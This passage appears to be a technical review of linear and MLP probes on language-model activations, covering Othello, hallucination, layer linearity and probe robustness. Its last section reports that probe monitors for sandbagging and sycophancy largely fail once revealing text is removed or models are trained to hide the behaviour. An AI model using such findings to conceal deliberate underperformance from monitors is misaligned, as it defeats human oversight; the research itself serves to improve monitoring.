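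Later work overturned the experiment's conclusion about nonlinearity, even though the experiment had plenty of data, an untrained baseline and a test of whether the model used the information. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. In the same comparison, linear probes for black and white reached at most 75.0%, and MLP probes 98.7%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5%.

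The linear probe for black and white scored about what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc, because about half the squares in these positions are empty. Its 75% accuracy therefore suggests that it learned almost nothing about colour. Colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is, and the MLP probe could combine the two itself. Colour was of little use to the model, because the legality of a move depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, which suggests how the model keeps track of ownership.

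They added these directions to the model's activations and confirmed that the model uses them. To change an opponent's disc into the current player's, they pushed the activation along the "mine" direction for that square. The model's predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more elaborate editing method and 2.72 without any edit.

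Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, but the gap between linear and MLP probes depends on the labels as well as the model. The two sets of labels carry the same information if you know whose turn it is. Yet one produces a gap of about 24 points, while with the other, linear probes are already so accurate that MLP probes could barely improve on them. Othello had few alternative labels to try. For a concept such as truthfulness or difficulty, there is no list of possible relabellings, so a researcher who finds a gap can rarely rule out that a better definition would close it.

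### A feature hidden from linear probes

In a puzzle that the training organisation BlueDot set for AI safety students, the gap between linear and MLP probes comes from how the model stores a feature, not from how the feature is labelled. The model is a small classifier that detects whether a short text contains a number, a question, a colour, food, sentiment, a country, a person or a body part, with more than 95% accuracy on each. At its second layer, which has 64 entries, seven of these eight features lie along directions and one does not. The students have to identify that feature and work out how the model stores it.

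Training a linear probe and an MLP probe on all eight features is enough to find the one that the linear probe misses. On seven features, both probes have an AUROC of about 0.995 or more. On countries, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.487, which is no better than guessing, while the MLP probe has 0.987.

The "country" feature does not appear to be a simple combination of two of the other seven features, a possibility raised by the Othello result. Joining each of the 21 pairs with "and", "or" or "exclusive or" gives 63 candidates, and none matches the country label on more than 51.2% of texts. The explanation therefore has to lie in the layout of the activations.

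Activations for texts with a country turn out to be shorter on average, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that also uses the squares and products of the activation's eight main components reaches 0.973. Almost all of its success comes from a single axis, which has a cosine of 0.87 with the direction for food. With made-up positions, the layout along this axis looks like this:

| Position | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
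|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Country? | no | yes | yes | no |

The sign of a text's position along the food direction shows whether it mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. Any threshold along this direction leaves "no country" texts on the wrong side or splits the "country" texts in two. Both groups have an average position of zero, so the mean difference is also zero. On the real activations, the squared position along the food direction predicts countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and countries occur independently in the texts, so the model is not using a correlation between them.

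The puzzle shows that comparing linear and MLP probes can reveal a feature that linear probes miss completely. It is weak evidence of how often large language models store features this way, because the classifier is tiny and its makers wanted a feature of this kind. One solver also produced such a feature deliberately by training a new classifier with a penalty for letting a linear probe detect countries. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.519, while the MLP probe still reached 0.974.

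### When the two probes score the same

Linear and MLP probes usually perform similarly on activations from large language models. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a mean AUROC of 0.741 for linear probes and 0.763 for MLP probes across four models and four styles of medical writing. *MedProb* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on two models that answer questions about medical images. Accuracy was 81.4% with the linear probe and 81.6% with the MLP on the first model, and 81.3% and 80.9% on the second. But on a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, the MLP scored 11 points lower than the linear probe on the first model and 5 points lower on the second.

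The most careful comparison is by Lee, Seo and Lim, who trained linear and MLP probes to distinguish factual answers from hallucinated ones (fluent but false). The two probes differed by at most 0.002 AUROC in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, which had about 4,000 to 20,000 examples each. They also showed that a researcher who tunes only the MLP probe can easily report a nonlinear signal by mistake. On the chat-tuned versions of the models, a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights scored 0.935 and an MLP probe scored 0.950. When they made the linear probe's penalty a thousand times stronger, its score rose to 0.957.

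Lee, Seo and Lim's other main argument for a simple layout is weaker. When they removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, detection fell to an AUROC of 0.499. But removing that direction makes the two averages equal, and the EleutherAI proof shows that a linear probe must then fail, whatever else the activations contain. Training an MLP probe on the edited activations would have shown whether any other signal remained.

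Equal scores from linear and MLP probes are less informative when data are scarce. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) tested whether language models represent the misconceptions behind wrong answers in school mathematics. For the inequality 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, for example, a pupil who chooses 2 ≤ n may have repeated an operation instead of inverting it. The study kept only the 23 misconceptions that occurred at least 15 times in the data, which left 565 wrong answers. Six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters were given each question, once with the wrong answer and once without, and probes were trained to identify the misconception. No topic appeared in both the training and the test set, so a probe could not benefit from memorising topics.

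Kavuri and colleagues measured success by macro-F1, which combines the share of a category's cases that the probe finds with how often it is right when it names that category, then averages the result over all categories. Guessing scores 0.043. When the models also saw the wrong answer, linear probes scored 0.330 to 0.389. The MLP probes scored lower in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by at most 0.024, and higher in the other, by 0.012.

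Kavuri and colleagues think this suggests that the information is linearly accessible, but they warn that 565 examples may be too few for a larger probe. An MLP probe could easily miss a nonlinear pattern under these conditions. For the largest model, it had about 460,000 weights to learn from roughly 450 training examples, while the linear probe had about 82,000. Each test set held only about three examples per misconception, and scores varied by up to 0.09 between test sets. The researchers also did not tune either probe's settings.

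They ran the same experiment on a larger dataset, in which the probes had to identify the concept a question tests, such as ratios or compound interest. With 15,384 examples, the linear probes already scored 0.729 to 0.797, and the MLP probe scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. Because the labels changed along with the sample size, the two experiments can't establish whether more data revealed a small nonlinear component. The effective sample is also smaller than 15,384, since each of 3,846 questions appears four times, once for each wrong answer, and always with the same concept. Without a control task, one cannot tell whether the extra 0.02 or so comes from the model or from the MLP's greater capacity.

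MLP probes can do much worse than linear ones when samples are small. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested hallucination detection in Hindi, English and a mixture of the two. MLP probes rarely improved much on linear ones, and fell far behind in several conditions with little data and few examples of the rarer class. The paper presents this as further support for linear probes. The result is a good reason to prefer them for detection, but an MLP's overfitting doesn't show how the model stores truthfulness.

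Equal scores support the conclusion that a concept is linear only if there is evidence that the MLP probe could have learned a nonlinear pattern from the same amount of data. A researcher could test this with a made-up label, such as the exclusive-or of two features that a linear probe predicts well from the same activations. If the MLP probe cannot learn that label, its failure to beat the linear probe on the real one is only weak evidence that the concept is linear.

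### When the MLP probe scores higher

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem before it began to answer. In six of nine settings on mathematics problems, the linear and MLP probes were within 0.03 AUROC of each other. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the MLP probe was 0.07 ahead at predicting whether a single answer would be right but 0.08 behind at predicting whether the majority vote of five answers would be. On programming problems, the linear probe was ahead for all six models. For one model, the linear probe scored 0.91 and the MLP probe 0.56. These two probes were trained on 458 problems, of which the model solved about one in seven.

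The MLP probe had its largest lead over the linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. As reasoning effort rose from low to high, the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. At high effort, the MLP probe scored 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the model still represents its chance of success, but long reasoning makes the signal less linearly separable.

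The averages cover three datasets, and the separate results at high effort give a different picture:

| Dataset | Test problems | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The MLP probe is better than the linear probe only on AIME, a mathematics competition, and worse on both large datasets. The model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC rests on only 56 pairs of a solved and a failed problem. The linear probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly, which gives its AUROC of 0.375. Each of the two failed problems is in half of the pairs, so ranking just one of them differently could change the AUROC by up to 0.5. Elsewhere in the same work, a linear probe for AIME has an AUROC of 0.761 on the validation set and 0.286 on the test set.

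The linear probe also declined unevenly. On MATH it did slightly better at high effort than at low effort (0.855 against 0.848), and it dropped most on AIME. The rise from 0.64 to 0.76 is therefore very weak evidence that long reasoning makes the signal nonlinear.

In a related test, the probes ranked competition problems by how often the model would solve them. At high effort, the rank correlation with the actual success rate was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the MLP probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal may have become less accessible, not just nonlinear. But an MLP can copy a linear readout, so its low score shows that its training failed to find a signal that the linear probe found. It was trained on 640 problems, and each success rate came from only five attempts. The same number of problems was enough to predict how difficult humans found them, with correlations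 of 0.80 for the MLP and 0.83 for the linear probe. The small sample therefore seems to have hurt the MLP only when the signal was weak and noisy.

The gap that Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* is much harder to attribute to chance. They had three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then appended either "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to tell whether the appended word was right. It could not use the length or style of the answer to do this, because every answer appeared equally often with both labels.

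| Model | Training examples | Best linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 643,000 | 0.711 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.22 million | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.22 million | 0.632 | 0.732 |

The linear probe also needed this much data. When Bhandari and colleagues fitted it to 20,000 examples, it scored 0.054 lower on the Llama model and 0.033 lower on the Qwen model than when they used all the data. Using all the data closed 41% of the gap to the MLP on Llama and 25% on Qwen. The linear probe needs many examples because its weights depend on the covariance matrix Σ, which has millions of distinct entries to estimate. With the full data, further corrections for errors in Σ made almost no difference, so a poorly fitted linear probe no longer explains the remaining gap.

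But the label is an exclusive-or by construction. The appended word is right if the answer is correct and the word is "True", or if the answer is wrong and the word is "False". A model could store whether the answer is correct along one direction and the appended word along another, and the MLP probe would combine them, as an MLP probe did with ownership and turns in Othello. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLP may be doing this. The linear probes score above 0.5, which suggests that the models also compute some of the agreement between answer and word themselves.

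This may also be why their result differs from that of Lee, Seo and Lim, who found no gap for hallucinations. Lee, Seo and Lim labelled answers only by whether they were factual, and took the answers from a dataset instead of the model. In a small trial, they applied the mean-difference direction from the dataset's answers to answers that a model had written, and it did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.477. The two groups were therefore probably measuring different things. Bhandari and colleagues suggest training probes at the appended word to predict whether the answer is correct, without involving the word in the label. If the linear probe did as well as the MLP there, the exclusive-or in the label would be the likely source of the gap.

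## How readability changes from layer to layer

"Linear at layer 12" can mean that a linear probe predicts the concept well from that layer's activations, or that the layer's computation is close to a linear map, so one fitted matrix could replace it. These properties are related, but neither implies the other.

Suppose a layer treats each token separately and is exactly linear, so that it turns h into h′ = Mh + c. For any probe weights w applied after the layer,

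w·h′ = (Mᵀw)·h + w·c

If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix M, a probe with weights w on the output gives the same result as a probe with weights Mᵀw on the input. An exactly linear layer can therefore preserve or destroy a concept's linear readability, but cannot increase it. Any increase has to come from nonlinear computation or from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. A highly nonlinear layer may still leave readability unchanged, because it only adds to the residual stream, and whatever it does not write over passes through.

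### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the broadest layer-by-layer comparison. It tested 25 models in six languages, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. For a word such as "walked", one probe predicted the lemma (the dictionary form, "walk") and another predicted the inflection (past tense). The English data had about 55,000 words, 7,848 lemmas and eight types of inflection.

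The linear probes identified 80% to 100% of lemmas in the first layers, but their accuracy fell with depth. It dropped from 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large and from 95% to 25% in the Turkish models, but only to between 60% and 80% in the Russian ones. Accuracy on inflection stayed high at every layer, at 90% to 100% in most languages and 85% to 92% in Turkish. Next-word prediction, which might lead a model to discard the current word by the last layer, cannot fully explain the drop for lemmas, because DeBERTa does not predict the next word and its accuracy also fell sharply.

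Li and Subramani conclude that lemma information becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. In English, their MLP probes lost less accuracy than their linear probes in later layers and scored 0.1 to 0.3 higher in most models. However, the probes differed in training loss as well as architecture. The linear probes minimised squared error, while the MLPs minimised cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The MLPs also had only 64 hidden units, too few to copy the linear probes. Copying one linear score takes two units, and a lemma probe has thousands of scores, one per lemma.

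The results outside English are also inconsistent. Li and Subramani report that linear probes beat MLPs on lemmas in all five other languages, by 0.2 to 0.5. But in their detailed French results, averaged over layers, the MLP scores higher in nearly every category. For nouns in the model trained only on French, the MLP scored 0.894 and the linear probe 0.749. In English, Pythia-6.9B goes against the general trend. On its nouns, the MLP scored 0.774 and the linear probe 0.856. The decline in linear readability is well supported, but it remains unclear how much of the information that linear probes can no longer read is still present in nonlinear form.

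For inflection, the MLP and linear probes usually scored within 0.02 of each other. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored lower, at 0.65 to 0.90, and their accuracy fell with depth. A decision tree usually splits the data on one entry of the activation at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding a direction that combines thousands of entries. A researcher who used only random forests might have concluded that inflection fades with depth, although linear probes could still read it at the last layer. Li and Subramani did not run random forests on lemmas because training one for each of thousands of lemmas required too much computation.

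The high overall accuracy for inflection mostly reflects common forms, so a linear probe and an MLP can have nearly identical accuracy curves and still differ widely on a rare form. Superlatives make up 0.5% of the English words. Averaged over the layers of BERT-Base, the linear probe identified 75.9% of them and the MLP 93.9%, while on singular nouns the two scored 97.1% and 97.4%. The gap on superlatives may not mean that BERT encodes them nonlinearly, because the test set had only 52 of them and squared error is a poor loss for rare classes.

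Selectivity, measured with control tasks, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and near zero for lemmas. Low selectivity is expected for lemmas because the real task and the control task both amount to recognising a word and recalling its label.

### Where sentiment, truth and misconceptions peak

Sentiment and emotion depend on a whole passage, so a single token's activation can represent them only after attention has gathered information from other tokens. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) probed for seven emotions at five depths. At the embedding layer, accuracy was about 14%, no better than guessing. It peaked halfway through Llama 3.2-3B and three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B.

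*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) ranked film reviews along an axis from negative to positive emotion and tested six depths. In standard models, the ranking was best at 50% to 67% of the depth. AUROC varied by at most 0.02 within that range, so it matters little which layer there scored highest. In models trained to imitate the output of reasoning models, AUROC peaked at 86% of the depth or later and was more than 0.20 lower at mid-depth, so a researcher who used the middle layer by default would miss much of the signal.

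The survey by Lee and colleagues reports similar results for other concepts. Probing and steering for political stance both worked best in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering for truthfulness, hallucination, refusal, sycophancy, persuasion and pessimism worked best at layer 15. Probes for dates and geographical locations stopped improving about halfway through the model. The best-known theorems about linear representation apply only to the last layer, and Lee and colleagues list the mismatch with these results as an open problem.

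In contrast, Kavuri and colleagues found that probes for misconceptions in school mathematics scored highest in the last or second-to-last layer of all six models. They also recorded where each concept emerged, defined as the first layer where the probe's score had risen 80% of the way from chance to its best. Misconceptions emerged at 28% to 53% of the model's depth, and the correctness of an answer at 57% to 96%. Misconceptions also emerged first in every model with thresholds of 60% and 70%, but correctness emerged first in two of the six with a threshold of 90%.

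This order of emergence is weak evidence that the models recognise the type of error before they recognise that there is an error. The signal for correctness was weak. In Gemma-2-2B, the best macro-F1 was 0.575, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the 80% threshold was only 0.06 above chance, and small fluctuations in such a curve can move the emergence layer a long way. The probes also found misconceptions almost as well when the model had seen the question but not the wrong answer. They may therefore have partly detected the type of question, which a model could represent early without having checked any answer.

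### Spatial relations in CLIP

A linear probe's accuracy can fall because the information disappears or because the model stores it nonlinearly. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* tried to distinguish these possibilities in CLIP. The researchers trained probes on ordinary captions to identify which of 16 spatial relations each caption described. They then changed the relation, for example from "A cup is on a table" to "A cup is beneath a table", and tested whether the probe identified the new relation. The score is the share of successes minus the 1/16 expected from guessing, so a perfect probe scores 0.938. All the probes in the table read the activation at the end of the caption, except those in the last row, which received only a list of the caption's words.

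| Layer | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word list | 0.359 | 0.218 |

The MLP probe's advantage over the linear probe disappeared by layer 10, and neither probe matched a linear probe on the word list at any layer. If later layers had moved the relation into a nonlinear form, the MLP probe should have kept its score while the linear probe lost accuracy. The researchers infer, mainly from these results, that CLIP loses the relation instead of keeping it in a nonlinear form.

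They also probed the relation word's own tokens, where a linear probe scored 0.930 at the last layer, close to the maximum. The relation word could still be identified at its own position, but little of this information reached the end of the caption, which CLIP compares with the image. Averaging over all the caption's tokens raised the score only from 0.070 to 0.093. CLIP's matching of captions to images suggests the same, without relying on a probe. When the researchers changed the relation in a caption, the image matched the original caption better than the changed one in only 34% of cases, compared with 62% when they changed a colour.

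The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a nonlinear code. The MLP probe had only about 1,200 training captions, and it scored lower than the linear probe on the word list, which suggests that it needed more data. Most captions also had five sentences, and a summary of that length of text may reasonably omit a preposition. With one-sentence captions, the linear score at the end of the caption rose to 0.487, about half the word-list score of 0.938. Loss is still the better explanation, but the long captions make it look more severe than it is for a single sentence.

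### Replacing a layer with a matrix

Measuring how linear a layer's own computation is requires no concept labels. The researcher runs ordinary text through the model and records what enters the layer (x) and what comes out (y) for thousands of tokens. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W and offset b that minimise

sum of ‖Wx + b − y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term keeps the weights small. One measure of success is R², the share of the variance in y that the fitted map explains on new text. Another is to put the map into the model in place of the original layer and see how much the perplexity rises. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

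An early result seemed to show that layers are almost entirely linear. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the residual stream before and after each layer and found linearity scores of about 0.99 in models such as GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM. With both sets of activations centred on their averages and scaled to a total size of 1, the score is

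1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

where each row of X is a token's activation before the layer and each row of Y is its activation after it. This is the R² of the best linear fit.

But the layer's output includes its input. If F is what the layer adds, then Y = X + F before scaling, and a linear map can reproduce the X part perfectly. The only error comes from the nonlinear part of F:

score = 1 − (1 − R²_F) · variance of F / variance of Y

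Here R²_F is the score for predicting F alone. If F has 1% of the variance of Y, the score for predicting Y is at least 0.99 even when F is completely nonlinear. Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed that each layer adds little to the stream and that the scores fell considerably when they subtracted the input. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score to models that process both images and text, and also includes a version without the residual part.

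*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) avoids the problem by fitting only what each MLP adds. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, R² rose from 0.79 at the first layer to 0.996 at the third, fell to 0.22 at the ninth and recovered to 0.71 at the last. Pythia-160M is the same size and uses the same activation function, but its R² followed a very different pattern, with 0.45 at the second layer and 0.99 at the last. How linear an MLP is therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

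Even these figures need care, because R² gives the most weight to the entries that vary most. In the third layer of GPT-2, the fit had an R² of 0.996, but the median R² for a single entry of the output was only 0.16, because one direction with very high variance accounted for almost the whole score. Such directions are common. Li and Subramani found that a single direction held at least 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, yet their probes could still detect inflection there. A fit can therefore explain nearly all the variance and still miss most of what a probe would find.

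The fitting method also affects the measured fit. When Whipp trained the linear map step by step instead of solving for it exactly, R² for GPT-2's second layer was about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, compared with 0.95 for the exact solution. A researcher who stopped there would have wrongly attributed the low R² to nonlinearity instead of slow training.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced the MLP in one layer at a time with a ridge regression and measured the effect on perplexity. He fitted each regression to that MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows how much perplexity rose for the layers where replacement raised it least and most.

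| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

In GPT-2, most MLPs can be replaced one at a time by linear maps with little damage to the model, but this doesn't show that the MLPs are linear. Balogh points out that if an MLP adds little to the residual stream, the layer as a whole is nearly linear however nonlinear the MLP is. It helps to compare replacing a layer with deleting it, because if deletion does equally little damage, a successful replacement is weak evidence of linearity. Razzhigaev and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that linear replacements with some further training did less damage than deletion, so the fitted maps preserved some of what the layers did.

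R² does not predict how much perplexity rises either. In a 160-million-parameter Llama model, the linear map for the first MLP had an R² of 0.96, but replacing the MLP with it raised perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. In TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, R² was 0.04 to 0.07 for the two MLPs that Whipp tested, but replacing either one added 3 to 5 points to a base of about 20.

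Loss also rises sharply on some tokens even where the average increase is small. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003, but for one token in twenty it was 0.45 or more, which lowers the probability of the correct token by at least a third. Balogh tried to list the words that need the nonlinear computation, but the list didn't carry over to other Wikipedia articles, because whether a word needs it depends on context.

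Replacing several MLPs at once raises perplexity much more than their separate effects combined. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases multiplied, replacing all 12 MLPs would raise perplexity by about 34%. The actual increase was 246%, and 72% remained after the rest of the model was trained further.

Balogh also claims that the nonlinearity in four middle layers was harmful, but removing it altogether was slightly worse than keeping it. He bases the claim on a 10.2% fall in perplexity after he replaced those MLPs with linear maps and trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. Further training brought the fall to 13.5%, but training the original model for as long lowered perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version that mixed the linear maps with the original MLPs did better, with a fall of 17.3%.

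### Flat curves and where a model uses a concept

If one early layer writes a concept to the residual stream and no later layer overwrites it, every later probe will find it, even if the model never uses it again. This explains a probe scoring 95% at every layer more simply than assuming that the model works with the concept throughout.

The words in the text may also account for most of a probe's accuracy. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained linear sentiment probes on four diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly revising a whole sequence instead of adding one token at a time. In the smallest model, accuracy was already 80.9% at layer 0 and peaked at only 84.7%. In the two larger models, it started at 86% to 89%. A word like "superb" indicates a reviewer's opinion before the model has done much computation, so only the increase over layer 0 can show what the later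 layers contribute.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a stricter check based on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The researchers use a linear map to predict the model's activations from these vectors, subtract the prediction, and probe the remainder. If accuracy drops sharply, the probe was probably using information already present in the individual words. To test whether the subtraction itself causes the drop, they also remove a random part of the activations with the same variance, and repeat the procedure with the word vectors assigned to the wrong items.

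Researchers usually train a new probe at each layer, so a flat accuracy curve may not follow a single direction. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) applied probes from one layer to the activations of another. Some components of an emotion were highly readable in very early layers, but the probes trained there did poorly on later layers. Two layers can therefore have the same probe accuracy even if the model represents the concept differently in each, or if the early probe relies on superficial cues.

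Steering doesn't show that a direction affects what the model writes if the researcher measures the effect with another probe. Li and Subramani added vectors for inflection to the activations and changed their MLP probe's predictions almost completely at most layers. The vectors moved the activations across the probe's boundary, but this doesn't show that the model would have written "walked" instead of "walk". Probes can also read a concept at different layers from those where other methods work. Logit-lens accuracy tends to rise in late layers, while function vectors, which are directions taken from prompts with worked examples, can steer from early layers.

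To find which layers use a concept, a researcher has to change the activations at different depths and measure how the model's output changes. Removing the concept at layer 10 tests all the layers after it. If removal at layer 10 changes the output but removal at layer 20 does not, the layers in between used the concept. This can happen even when a probe has 95% accuracy at both layers in the unmodified model.

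## Probes on new data and in deployed monitors

A linear probe can score well on held-out examples without detecting the intended concept. If every favourable review in a dataset is about a comedy and every unfavourable one is about a thriller, a probe for praise may detect comedy instead. The test set won't reveal this, because it contains the same correlation, and neither will a control task. Revealing it requires data that breaks the correlation, such as favourable reviews of thrillers. However, even a probe for the right concept may fail on these new combinations of concepts, as in the superposition experiments.

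### Three benchmarks and three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as a test of one type of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (working out what must follow), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from cases) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

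All the deductive questions came from LogiQA, all the inductive ones from ARC and all the abductive ones from αNLI, so a probe for the type of reasoning is also a probe for the dataset. The datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and format. For example, αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. The number of options was not the only cue, because the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when αNLI was left out.

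To test whether such differences explained the whole result, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation from its dataset, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. However, subtracting everything that the dataset predicts makes the three class averages almost equal, so a linear probe would fail even if the model did represent types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length.

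Their other tests are also weak evidence against separate reasoning modes. When they matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three types, the match agreed with the benchmark's intended type in 42.5% of cases, slightly above chance. They also steered the model along the difference between two class averages, on at most 15 questions it had answered wrongly. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same length (p = 0.286). With so few questions, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect.

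The 100% accuracy is therefore no evidence that Qwen3-14B has separate reasoning modes, but the study doesn't show that it lacks them either. Settling the question would take a single dataset with all three types of reasoning in the same format. An MLP probe would not help, because knowing which dataset an example came from would still be enough to predict its label perfectly.

### Medical questions in four registers

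When a probe fails on a new dataset, the cause could be the writing style, the topic or how the wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto tried to separate these causes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, a clinician's shorthand notes and internet slang. For example, the same question appears as "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in shorthand and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in slang.

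The linear probes were trained on 400 of the textbook questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows mean AUROC across the models. The specialty test used separate probes, trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others.

| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook to patient | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.047 |
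| Textbook to slang | 0.775 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Textbook to clinical notes | 0.775 | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| New specialties | 0.784 | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| MedQA to MMLU-medical | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedQA to MedMCQA | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.21 |

Performance fell by an average of 0.095 across the three new registers. Training on a mixture of all four registers recovered 0.061 of that drop and lowered performance on textbook questions by at most 0.033. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams, the probe did little better than guessing. A probe trained on MedMCQA also did badly on MedQA, with an AUROC of 0.607.

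The researchers' own checks suggest that the MedQA probe does worse on MedMCQA partly because it relied on how Sonnet rewrote the correct and wrong answers in its training data. Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten answers but only 0.52 on MedMCQA's original ones. When the researchers trained and tested probes on MedQA's original answers, AUROC was 0.653 instead of 0.775. On 100 MedMCQA items, the MedQA probe scored 0.559 when only the questions were rewritten in MedQA's style and 0.727 when Sonnet rewrote the items in full, including the answers. The researchers rule out question format because of the 0.559 result, and by elimination they suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written.

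The MLP probe averaged 0.763 and the linear probe 0.741 on a test that included new versions of questions the probes had seen in textbook style. On unseen questions, the MLP probe's lead was larger, at 0.037. The researchers concluded that the MLP probe offered no meaningful gain because the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and register. But overlapping intervals do not show that two probes are equally good, and the MLP probe had the higher average in every register. Its largest lead was on clinical notes, where the linear probe was weakest.

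The mean-difference direction did about as well as the trained linear probe at the same layer, averaging 0.724 against 0.721. It scored lower on textbook questions, but its score fell less when the register changed, by 0.075 on average compared with 0.095 for the probe. On clinical notes it scored 0.070 higher. The researchers attribute the probe's larger drop to its penalty on large weights. This is unlikely, because a stronger penalty moves a probe towards the mean difference. A better explanation is that the trained probe cancels noise using correlations that change with the register, while the mean difference does not use those correlations.

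### Removing the text that gives the answer away

A monitor for dishonest or harmful behaviour can score well by detecting words that announce the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered the AUROC of linear probes by 0.08 to 0.38. The paper also tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

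The probes were clearly less useful without text that mentioned the behaviour. They may have only ever detected the words, or the models may represent a behaviour less clearly when the text doesn't mention it.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger change for probes that detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed highly predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. At that AUROC, the probe ranked malicious requests below harmless ones more than 90% of the time, so it still separated the two groups, though the paper describes the result as a collapse. Removing the words may have both eliminated the old difference between the groups and introduced a new one in the opposite direction.

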